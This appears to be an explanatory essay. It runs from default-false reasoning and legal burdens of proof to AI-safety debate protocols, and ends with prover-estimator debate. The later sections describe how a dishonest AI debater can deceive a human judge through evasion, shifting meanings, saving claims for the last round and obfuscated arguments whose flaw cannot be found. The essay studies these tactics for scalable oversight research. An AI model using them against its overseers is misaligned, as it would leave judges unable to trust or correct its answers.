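Estimating *d* is difficult. A testing team can plant known bugs and count how many the testers find, although planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. Without some estimate of *d*, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

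Real searches also produce false alarms. If a search finds apparent evidence for a false claim with probability *f*, we replace 1 − *p* in the formula by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Medical trials are the standard example. By convention, researchers call a result with a P value above 0.05 "not significant". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned that people misinterpret such results. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of working, and a trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a non-significant result lowers the probability that the treatment works to 0.17. If it had only a 20% chance, the same result lowers the probability only to 0.46.

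Finding nothing is evidence against a claim whenever the search was more likely to find something if the claim were true than if it were false, though this evidence is often very weak. Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is therefore a good warning but not quite true as a general statement.

### The default depends on the wording

If a programmer hasn't proved either "this function never returns a negative number" or its negation, "some input gives a negative number", default-false grading treats both claims as false. In practice, a team may grade only one. The function looks faulty if the team grades the first claim and fine if it grades the second, so the wording of the claim determines the result.

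Reiter found a formal version of the problem. Suppose a database contains only the entry "A or B". We can't prove either A or B from it, so the closed-world assumption adds "not A" and "not B", which together contradict the entry. The programmer's situation is the same, with A as "the function never returns a negative number" and B as "some input gives a negative number".

Reiter also proved that the contradiction can't arise in a consistent database made up entirely of Horn clauses, which include plain facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and negative statements, but not "A or B". Most ordinary databases fit this description. But their answers can still be wrong. If the programmer leaves out the entry saying that one of her two claims must be true, her database is consistent but still returns "false" for both, with no warning of the error.

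The calculation with *d* shows why neither answer is justified. A proof would be evidence for the first claim, but if she hasn't tried to write one, *d* is zero and she learns nothing from the lack of one. A bad input would be evidence for the second claim, but if only one exists, her 200 tests were almost certain to miss it, so *d* is also close to zero. If she had tested every input and none gave a negative result, *d* would be 1 and she could safely call the second claim false.

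Treating an unproven claim as false generally works better for claims that something exists than for claims that something never happens. A thorough search will often find a thing that exists, but a run of successes proves that a failure never happens only if it covers every case. There are exceptions, since a single input that causes a failure can be very hard to find even if it exists. An evaluator who wants to treat unproven claims as false should decide in advance which wording of each claim this applies to, and state how likely the search was to support that wording if it was true.

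### Conclusions that have to be withdrawn

In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but it can remove one drawn by default. Logicians call such default reasoning non-monotonic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), people who reason this way draw conclusions tentatively and reserve the right to retract them.

In an example from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, a travel program draws a series of conclusions about a holiday resort, each reasonable given the information it has at the time. The program starts with no information about the resort's location, so it concludes that the resort is away from the beach, since an advertisement would surely mention a beach. When somebody enters that the resort is on the beach, the program withdraws that conclusion and infers that guests can swim. It withdraws the inference about swimming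 when told that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city, then restores it when told that the city is in British Columbia.

Finding new evidence can drastically change a conclusion even when the earlier absence of that evidence had little effect on it. Sally Clark was an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a probabilistic model of the case by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil. In the model, the absence of signs of disease raises the probability of guilt from 0.29 to 0.31 for the first son and from 0.69 to 0.70 for the second. Bruising accounts for most of the rest of the increase. New evidence in the appeal showed that the first son did have a disease, which lowers the probability of guilt from 0.70 to less than 0.005. These figures depend on the probabilities that Fenton and Neil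 put in, but finding no disease could plausibly be weak evidence of guilt even though finding one was very strong evidence of innocence.

Anyone who uses defaults therefore needs to record which conclusions came from them and what else depends on those conclusions. Suppose the programmer's team reads "no bug listed" as "no negative outputs" and removes a safety check from another program that calls the function. When somebody finds the input that gives −7, the team has to correct the first conclusion and also put the check back. It will only know to put the check back if somebody wrote down why the team removed it.

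### Burden of proof

People often have to act before the evidence settles a question. A court must convict or acquit, and a team must release a program or hold it back. A burden of proof sets what they should do in the meantime without requiring them to believe the claim is true or false. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, likewise describes legal presumptions as practical instructions for how a court should proceed until somebody meets a particular burden of evidence.

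*Putting the 'presumption' back in the 'presumption of innocence'* argues that the presumption of innocence is a practical one, under which officials imagine that the defendant is innocent and proceed on that basis. It would be very odd as a belief, because police officers would have to believe that a suspect was innocent while also suspecting her of the crime. Similarly, Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that an acquittal can be legitimate even if nobody fully believes that the defendant is innocent. Many philosophers hold that a conviction, by contrast, requires evidence that makes it rational to believe in guilt.

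Which side should bear the burden? One answer compares the costs of the two possible errors. Let *g* be the probability of guilt. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − *g*) times the cost of convicting an innocent person, and acquitting has an expected cost of *g* times the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting is cheaper when

*g* / (1 − *g*) > cost of a false conviction / cost of a false acquittal.

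If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt, *g*, exceeds 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a dispute over money, the threshold is 0.5. *Burden of Proof*, a law review article, compares this to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The doctor weighs the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one, taking into account how likely the patient is to be sick.

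The programmer's team can reason in the same way. Suppose the function controls a medical pump, and releasing a faulty version would be 99 times as bad as delaying a sound one. The team should release it only if the probability that it never returns a negative number exceeds 0.99. If the function instead picks background colours in a game, and delaying a sound version would be four times as bad as releasing a faulty one, a probability above 0.2 is enough. At a probability of 0.5, the team should hold back the pump function and release the game function, although it is equally confident in both.

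This also solves the problem with wording, because the default applies to the release decision rather than to a sentence. Requiring a probability above 0.99 that there are no bad inputs is the same as requiring a probability below 0.01 that there are some, so rephrasing the claim doesn't change what the team should do. Similarly, some debate protocols put the burden of proof on the prover, and precautionary rules for AI systems put it on whoever claims a system is safe.

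The calculation ignores the option of collecting more evidence, which a programmer usually has and a jury doesn't. It may also be wrong to treat proof as a probability above some threshold. Ross discusses a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell which one didn't. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.99, well above the threshold, yet many people would refuse to convict any of them. One explanation is that the evidence against the innocent prisoner is the same as the evidence against the others. Philosophers call a belief "sensitive" if the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. The belief that a flight doesn't exist because it isn't in the timetable is sensitive, since we would expect a real flight to be listed. The belief that a bug doesn't exist because it isn't on the bug list is not sensitive, since a real bug would probably be missing anyway.

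Ross objects that sensitivity is too strict for courts, since a false belief is never sensitive, yet a careful court can reasonably convict an innocent person on misleading evidence. He mentions the reply that we should judge the method by how often it gets such cases right. For default-false, *d* is roughly that measure.

### The Scottish "not proven" verdict

Most legal systems allow two criminal verdicts. Laudan (2010), in *Need Verdicts Come in Pairs?*, points out that "not guilty" would be more accurate as "guilt not proven". If the threshold for conviction is 0.9, a defendant whose probability of guilt is 0.85 gets the same verdict as one whose probability is 0.02. Laudan (2016), in *‘Not Guilty’*, complains that the public therefore can't tell from an acquittal whether the person probably committed the crime, and that an acquittal does little for the reputations of innocent people.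 He recommends three verdicts and cites Scotland as a model.

For several hundred years Scottish courts could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". (Laudan mistakenly gives "not guilty" as "innocent".) Both "not guilty" and "not proven" were acquittals, and the difference between them was never clear. In *The Three-Verdict Problem*, Whiteley found eight plausible meanings for "not proven". He proposed that jurors should say "guilty" if they believe the accused committed the crime, "not guilty" if they believe the accused didn't, and "not proven" otherwise. This is close to bilateral evaluation, except that "not proven" would cover both a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence.

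The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict, and STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials* reports that the change took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the new rules cover jury trials in which the jury had not heard the indictment read before that date, and non-jury trials in which no witness had yet taken the oath. The Law Society still had significant concerns about removing the verdict.

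The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) gives the reasons for the change: the verdict had no definition in statute, many people misunderstood it, and it could leave complainers without closure and the accused with a lingering stigma. On the same date, the majority needed for a conviction rose from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10. The reform removed a way of expressing doubt but made it harder to convict when jurors have doubts.

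The government's complaint about clarity seems right, but it doesn't answer Laudan. Justice Secretary Angela Constance called the two remaining verdicts "unambiguous and clear". They are clear about what happens to the accused but less clear about the evidence, since "not guilty" now also covers cases that used to end in "not proven". A third verdict with an agreed definition might have avoided much of the confusion. The stigma would be harder to avoid, because telling the public that the evidence was inconclusive also tells them that nobody cleared the accused.

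## What do debate judges do with claims that nobody settles?

A debate judge usually has to pick a winner even if neither debater has proved anything, and her verdicts train the debaters. If she credits claims that nobody has checked, the debaters learn to make such claims, but if she ignores those claims, they learn to avoid arguments too long for her to check in full. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers who wrote instructions for judges repeatedly ran into one or the other problem.

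### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. The paper suggests telling the judge that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

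In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million). Alice gives a total and a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

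If Alice passes that check, the judge accepts her total and, with it, 20 unverified figures for the parts of the range that Bob passed over. This is a default-true rule. It seems reasonable here because Bob wanted to win and would have attacked a wrong figure if he had known of one.

Irving and colleagues used the same reasoning in a game about photographs. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob can see that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that Alice is right. The judge can also rely on claims that both debaters accept. In a dispute about a long proof, she may not know what the technical terms mean, but if both debaters accept the premises, she only has to check that the next line follows.

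A debater needs to find just one flaw to win, even if the opponent gave several arguments. This could unfairly defeat an argument that combines many weak pieces of evidence, so the paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each piece. An opponent can then attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

Under the 2018 proposal, the judge should also reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game with best play, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to tell. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that 100 moves are not enough. So a debater can verify or refute the claim that a question can't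 be settled in the debate, at least in a game with clear rules.

It's less clear how this would work for a question like whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, where Alice might argue that the two places are too different to compare. If that sort of argument usually wins, debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues point out that we would notice if agents pleaded ignorance all the time, but we might not notice a wrong plea that the other agent failed to answer.

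### OpenAI's 2019 rules

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the results when a team at OpenAI tried debate on people in the second half of 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

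Free-form debates didn't get there. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one to gain control of the conversation. Even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. The team therefore wrote stricter rules:

1. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four smaller claims, in at most 250 characters.
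3. Both simultaneously object to parts of the other's argument.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
5. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit (the number of further rounds allowed) drops by one. The winner of the new round wins the whole debate.
6. When the depth limit reaches zero or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides whether the claim in the final round is better with the objection or without it.

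In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. The next round is about whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and the round after that is about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge decides only the last question. How she should treat the other claims depends on how the debaters handled them.

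| What the debaters did | What the judge assumes |
|---|---|
| Both accepted the claim | The claim is true |
| Nobody objected, with rounds still left | There is no obvious objection that she would have accepted |
| One objected and the other conceded, with rounds still left | The objection is more likely than not to be valid |
| One objected and the other challenged, but the next round was about something else | Nothing in particular |

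The judge counts an argument as correct if nobody has shown a flaw in it. She also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so she can take a claim as true when both accept it.

That assumption will often be wrong, as Barnes and colleagues knew. They argue that the judge's verdicts only need to make honesty the best strategy, which requires an honest debater to beat a dishonest one more often than not. How the judge rules when both are lying doesn't change which strategy is best. This is a fair point about where training should end up, but it helps less with getting there. Early on, both debaters may make many false claims, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

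Agreement is also weak evidence when the debaters share a mistake. If two honest debaters both wrongly believe that Java's absolute-value function never returns a negative number, neither will object, and the judge will accept the claim.

The team was "pretty sure" that its instructions about conceded objections were wrong, because debaters choose what to concede based on what helps them win. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if she concedes a certain false objection, and an 85% chance if she contests it in a round that would decide the whole debate. She does better to concede. The judge then assumes that the objection is probably valid, although the judge would most likely have rejected it if the debaters had argued about it.

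In the discussion of Abram Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano described a later revision of the rules, under which one small dispute would no longer decide the whole debate. After a round about a smaller claim, the debaters would return to the original question and could make new arguments, but a debater who had made an untenable claim would receive a penalty.

### Cross-examination

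The stricter rules made vagueness a worse problem. Debaters had only 250 characters, so they had to use vague phrases, and a dishonest debater could decide what a phrase meant after seeing the opponent's attack.

Suppose the prover in the debate about the programmer's function argues that the function handles every input, and that a function which handles every input never returns a negative number. If the challenger disputes the first claim, the prover says "handles" means "doesn't crash", which makes the claim true. If the challenger disputes the second, the prover says "handles" means "gives a correct, non-negative result". No single reading supports both claims. The judge can't simply punish vagueness, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be vague too.

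The team's answer was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy has seen nothing after that point, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the latest attack. The debater can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer helps most. If the copies agree on a meaning, the debater attacks whichever claim is false on that reading, and if they disagree, the debater shows the judge the contradiction.

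In the argument about primes, the dishonest debater can get five primes up to 10 by counting 5 twice, once in "up to 5" and again in "between 5 and 10". He has to say in cross-examination whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, his count of two primes in the second range is wrong, since 7 is the only one. If it does, that count is right, but the ranges overlap, so he can't add the two counts together.

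Copying an AI model is easy, but the team had to approximate copying for human debaters. One method was to return to the earlier statement after a surprising answer and replay the debate from there. Another, which the team hadn't tested, was to keep one teammate out of the room and compare the two teammates' answers.

Irving and colleagues had already found that honest debaters do better when the liar has to commit to an answer. In their experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed six pixels in total to a simple image classifier acting as the judge. The liar won about 26% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, this fell to about 11%. The task is very far from a debate in words, but in both, the liar benefits from being able to put off choosing what to defend.

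A cross-examined debater can also decline to say whether a claim is true, replying that the claim is badly framed and that it isn't really correct to call it true or false. Barnes and colleagues give the sensible rule of thumb that a debater who has said this shouldn't be able to use the claim to advance an argument, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier answer.

This rule allows a third value because some claims are badly framed, and the judge shouldn't force a yes or a no on them. But an argument that needs C as a premise can't be accepted unless C is. If the prover won't say whether the function "handles" every input, she can't use that claim to show that the function never returns a negative number. The rule doesn't determine whether C is true, and it doesn't stop the other debater from using C. It also doesn't prevent a debater from reintroducing C in different words unless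 the opponent notices.

### From "true" to "better"

The next version of the rules went further, and judges mostly stopped deciding whether claims were true. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) gives the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so calling the sentence true seems wrong, but calling it false seems to imply that France has a king who isn't bald. Under the revised rules, the debaters give competing answers to a question, and the judge decides which is better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, the judge can decide that "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no" without needing a theory of truth-value gaps.

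The same change helps with claims that merely lack evidence. A debater who is asked whether the function ever returns a negative number can answer "200 random tests found no failure, and there is no proof". That answer is better than a flat "never" or "sometimes", and a judge can say so without settling the original claim. But this works only if one of the debaters offers the careful answer. If one says "never" and the other says "sometimes", the judge will still call one of them better, and a reader who sees only the verdict could easily mistake it for a finding about the function.

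Asking for the better answer also dealt with arguments made up of true but misleading claims. Previously, an honest debater had to attack a single claim, even when every claim was true and only the impression they gave together was false. The revised rules let a debater dispute which answer is better, given everything both debaters have said in the round.

### Demski's dilemma

In a July 2020 post, Demski asked whether any instruction to the judge would reward the long arguments that debate is meant for. He imagined people who can't add more than two numbers at a time and want an AI to add long lists. Suppose the list is 14, 9, 11, 16, 7, 12, 13 and 9, which adds up to 91, and a dishonest debater says 92.

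If all goes well, the debater splits his total of 92 into 50 for the first four numbers and 42 for the last four. His opponent disputes the 42, so he splits it into 19 for the first pair and 23 for the second. His opponent disputes the 23, and the judge checks it herself by adding 13 and 9. She gets 22, so she has caught him in a false claim.

Now suppose she credits only what the debaters have shown her. She knows that 13 and 9 make 22, and that the dishonest debater got it wrong. Nobody has shown her that the first four numbers add up to 50, or that 7 and 12 make 19, so she has little reason to believe that the total is 91. Catching one debater in a mistake isn't much evidence for the other's answer, particularly early in training, when both make many mistakes. As Demski points out, such a judge hardly rewards the opponent for exposing the lie. The longer the list, the less of it she can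 check, so neither debater has much reason to learn the method.

Trusting the debaters more doesn't obviously help. In one version of debate, the first speaker can choose the best answer and the second has to give a different one. A judge who knows this will expect the first speaker to be right, and may dismiss that speaker's mistakes as unimportant.

Demski also considered a rule under which a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge can see is false. If neither does, the judge follows her honest opinion. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote to show what might happen, the first AI says the total is 92 and declines to explain. The second AI says 91 and gives the sums of the two halves. The first AI accuses it of lying, again without explaining, and wins because the judge trusts the first speaker. If the first AI had broken the total down, it would only have given its opponent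 something to attack.

The alternative is to accept any statement, including a refutation, unless somebody refutes it, as judges of school debates often do. This gives the debaters a reason to explain themselves and answer each other, but it rewards whoever speaks last. If the dishonest debater ends by saying that the last four numbers add up to 42, that claim stands because there is no time to reply.

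Dung's argumentation frameworks have the same weakness when the list of arguments comes from a debate with a time limit. An argument with no attackers is "in", whether nobody could think of an attack or nobody had a chance to make one.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the next day that the weight of an unchallenged claim should depend on how much of the debate is left. If no rounds are left, the judge should make her best guess from what she has seen. If rounds remain and nobody wants to challenge anything, she should assume that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of the remaining length.

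In the adding example, the judge can check the sum of a pair herself. A claim about four numbers needs one extra round to split it into pairs, and a claim about eight needs two.

| Unchallenged claim | No rounds left | One round left | Two rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two numbers | She checks it herself | She checks it herself | She checks it herself |
| Sum of four numbers | Silence means nothing | Silence supports it | Silence supports it |
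| Sum of eight numbers | Silence means nothing | Silence supports it weakly, if at all | Silence supports it |

This removes most of the advantage of speaking last. A debater who ends with "the last four numbers add up to 42" gains very little, because the judge knows the opponent couldn't have replied.

If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, Christiano would want the judge to accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all obvious to her. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". Her uncertainty carries over to the claims that depend on X, so a debater does best to choose arguments that end in something the judge can check. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a later design in which the reward reflects the judge's uncertainty. For example, a judge who is 75% confident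 in one debater's answer gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty.

The more likely an opponent is to expose a false claim, the stronger the evidence their silence provides that the claim is true. Treating an unrefuted claim as true is therefore sound only when somebody would probably have refuted it if it were false.

Christiano conceded that the assumption about defending every statement won't hold early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by continuing. He also called it an open question how much a debater can justify in a debate of a given length.

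Demski wasn't fully persuaded. He asked why the debaters should know when the debate will end, since this lets them save indefensible statements for the last round. He suggested ending debates at random, so that a debater always expects the same number of further rounds. That would discourage debaters from saving statements for the end, but it would also cut off many long arguments. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, only about one debate in seven gets through another 19 rounds.

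He also worried about circular arguments too large for a debate to expose, and about chains of reasoning whose flaw lies far deeper than the debaters could reach. Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, thought that the judge should just state her honest opinion, and that debate could be useful even if limited to answers that an AI can fully explain to a person. Both sides of the dilemma then largely disappear, since the judge sees the whole argument. Demski liked this version better, and a follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues for a similar form of debate with different payoffs. But this version no longer offers hope of judging arguments that are too long for a person to read.

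### Obfuscated arguments

Christiano's rule takes into account whether the opponent had time to expose an error, but it doesn't help if the opponent had plenty of time and couldn't find the error.

The programmer's function shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital reports that a pump using the function displayed a negative number. Both debaters are sure that some 32-bit input makes the function fail, but the report doesn't include the input. The prover still claims that the function never fails, and splits this into two claims, one for each half of the possible inputs. One of these claims is false, but the challenger doesn't know which, so he guesses. The prover splits the half he picks in two, and the challenger guesses again.

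After 32 splits they reach a single input. The challenger was free to object throughout, but his probability of ending up at the bad input was about 1 in 4.3 billion. The judge runs the function on the input they reached and gets a good result, so under a default-true rule the prover wins with a claim that both debaters believe is false.

The OpenAI team had run into this problem in a real debate in 2019, when Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She thought it must, ignoring friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong.

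By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had found that debaters could often deliberately construct what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is wrong. It fails because of a small number of bad steps, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument has far too many steps to search at random.

They give a general recipe in formal logic for arguing for a false claim F. The debater chooses another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A then F". If A is false, the false one is "A", since logicians count "if A then F" as true whenever A is false. The debater then does the same to each of the two claims. Two levels give four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten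 levels give 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Real physics arguments are messier than this, but Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

### RSA-2048

A simple example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Nobody has publicly found the two primes, but a computer can quickly show that such factors exist, using a test that tells primes from other numbers without finding any factors.

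The honest debater says yes and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that, if the lemma holds, the test is always right about such numbers. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

(As worded, the example has a small gap. One of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it, so the honest debater would know which claim was false. The example works if both claims are about the smaller prime, with X chosen so that it's equally likely to be on either side.)

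The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but she can't tell which. If she could reliably tell each time the dishonest debater split a range, she would find the smaller prime after about a thousand splits, and so solve a problem that nobody has solved. She can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can then say the same about her proof.

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
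|---|---|---|
| What its author says | Every step is right | Every step is right |
| What the opponent says | There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it | There is an error somewhere, but I can't find it |
| Steps that the judge checks | Always right | Almost always right |
| Conclusion | True | False |

Spot checks barely help a judge find a single error in a long argument. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. If she started with a 50% probability that there was an error, finding nothing would lower it only to about 49.7%. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, she would need to check 9,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone able to check that many could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and run a checker over them.

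The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short computation, while the version a person could follow is too long for the AI to write down. This is the main reason for having debaters explore one path through an argument, and it means the judge depends on them to choose the right path.

A judge accepts both arguments under a default-true rule and rejects both when crediting only what they have checked. Barnes and Christiano therefore couldn't solve the problem just by changing the default.

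They didn't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about prime testing is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then treat the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof, and the honest debater's failure as no evidence for the claims about X. It's right to ask how hard a mistake would be to find in any unanswered argument, but the answer is often hard to settle. An expert may find an argument's approach suspicious because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, and have no way of showing this to somebody who hasn't. Mathematicians have also believed some wrong proofs for years, so even a thorough search can miss a mistake.

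Honest arguments can also be long and need every step to be right, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will distrust some honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, each argument had around 30 steps and was less than half finished. They estimated that the judge would often need to be at least 99% confident about an individual step to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. Even if each step is 99% likely to be right, an argument with 60 independent steps has only about a 55% chance of being entirely right.

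The judge also can't insist that debaters give their real reasons. An honest debater may have reached her answer through intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson couldn't check, and so may have to construct a different argument for the debate.

Earlier proofs that debate works assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, without this assumption, a judge can rely on an unrefuted argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. Later researchers have built protocols around the second condition. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

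## How do debate protocols work when unsettled claims count against their maker?

Barnes and Christiano showed that a judge can't trust a long argument just because nobody has found a flaw in it. One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, so that an honest opponent can look at every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can always succeed with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. These protocols require a model to be able to write the argument down.

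Later protocols again follow a single path through a long argument, but they put the burden of proof on the prover. If the debaters can't tell where an argument might be wrong, the prover earns little or nothing for it.

### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers proposed the first of these protocols a year later. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the challenger with an estimator, who only gives probabilities. Under the rules as they revised them in July 2026, a debate runs like this:

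1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for working out the claim from the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they go together, for example that exactly one of them is false.
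4. Software draws a random set of answers from those probabilities and works out whether they would make the claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", she gains this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the earlier probability minus this number.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. After *d* splits the judge answers the last subclaim, and that answer takes the place of the random draw.

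The prover also gets an opening reward if an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability matches hers. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for the opening reward to 1 for the judge's check. The number ρ limits how much an argument may depend on individual subclaims.

Suppose the claim is that the programmer's function gives a negative result for fewer than 1.5% of inputs. Three teams have written test reports, and everyone agrees that the claim holds if at least two of the reports are sound. In fact all three are. There is one split, and ρ is 1.5. These are the prover's average rewards if she tells the truth:

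| What the estimator does | Opening reward | Comparison with the reports | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 to the claim and to every report | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives 0.2 to the claim, then 1 to every report | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Gives 0.2 to the claim, then about 0.47 to every report | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

An estimator who lies about the claim saves some of the opening reward. He then has to contradict himself or lie about the reports too, and either costs him more than he saved. (In the last row, he says that there is an 80% chance that exactly two reports are unsound, which matches his 0.2 for the claim.)

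In the hospital pump example from the discussion of obfuscated arguments, both debaters know that a single 32-bit input makes the function fail, but neither knows which. The prover still claims that the function never fails, and splits the inputs in half. The estimator gives her claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one half contains the bad input, and gives each half a probability of 0.5. Whichever half the prover picks, she can't tell whether 0.5 is too high or too low.

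After 32 splits they reach a single input, and the estimator's probability that it works is one part in 4.3 billion below 1. If the prover says "too low", she is almost always right and gains one part in 4.3 billion, but in the very rare case that she has picked the bad input, she loses nearly 1. Her average gain is zero, so the estimator has won without finding the flaw, whereas under a default-true rule the prover would have won nearly every time.

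If neither debater has any idea whether a bad input exists, the estimator can say 0.5. The prover then gets half the opening reward on average, whichever answer she gives. She earns less than if she knew the answer, but more than if she told a lie that the estimator recognised.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and one against dishonest ones. The first, completeness, applies when the prover knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that might come up, and when her breakdown of the question is stable. She then earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by telling the truth, however much computing power the estimator has.

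Soundness says that for any prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, who limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. A prover who is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most 80% of what an honest prover could, plus the margin. This part doesn't require stability. Both parts assume that every question has a checkable proof of "yes" or of "no".

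To define stability, let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and *M* the rule for combining them. The breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every way of drawing random answers *z*′ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

If no subclaim's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the claim's probability is off by at most ρ points. In the example with three reports, the conclusion is wrong only if at least two reports are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong with probability 0.3, the three reports' probabilities of error must add up to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. This gives ρ = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the conclusion had required all three reports to be sound, one error would have been enough to make it wrong, and ρ would be 3.

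This corrected definition, from the July 2026 revision, measures errors by each subclaim's own (marginal) probability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the original rules, in which the estimator could make each probability conditional on the truth of earlier subclaims. Suppose ten subclaims are all true, and the estimator falsely says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. Each marginal probability is 0.9, an error of only 0.1. But given that the first nine are true, the estimator has to give the tenth a probability of 0, an error of 1. The same lie can therefore produce much smaller errors in the marginal probabilities than in the conditional ones, so an argument has to be sturdier to count as stable under the new definition.

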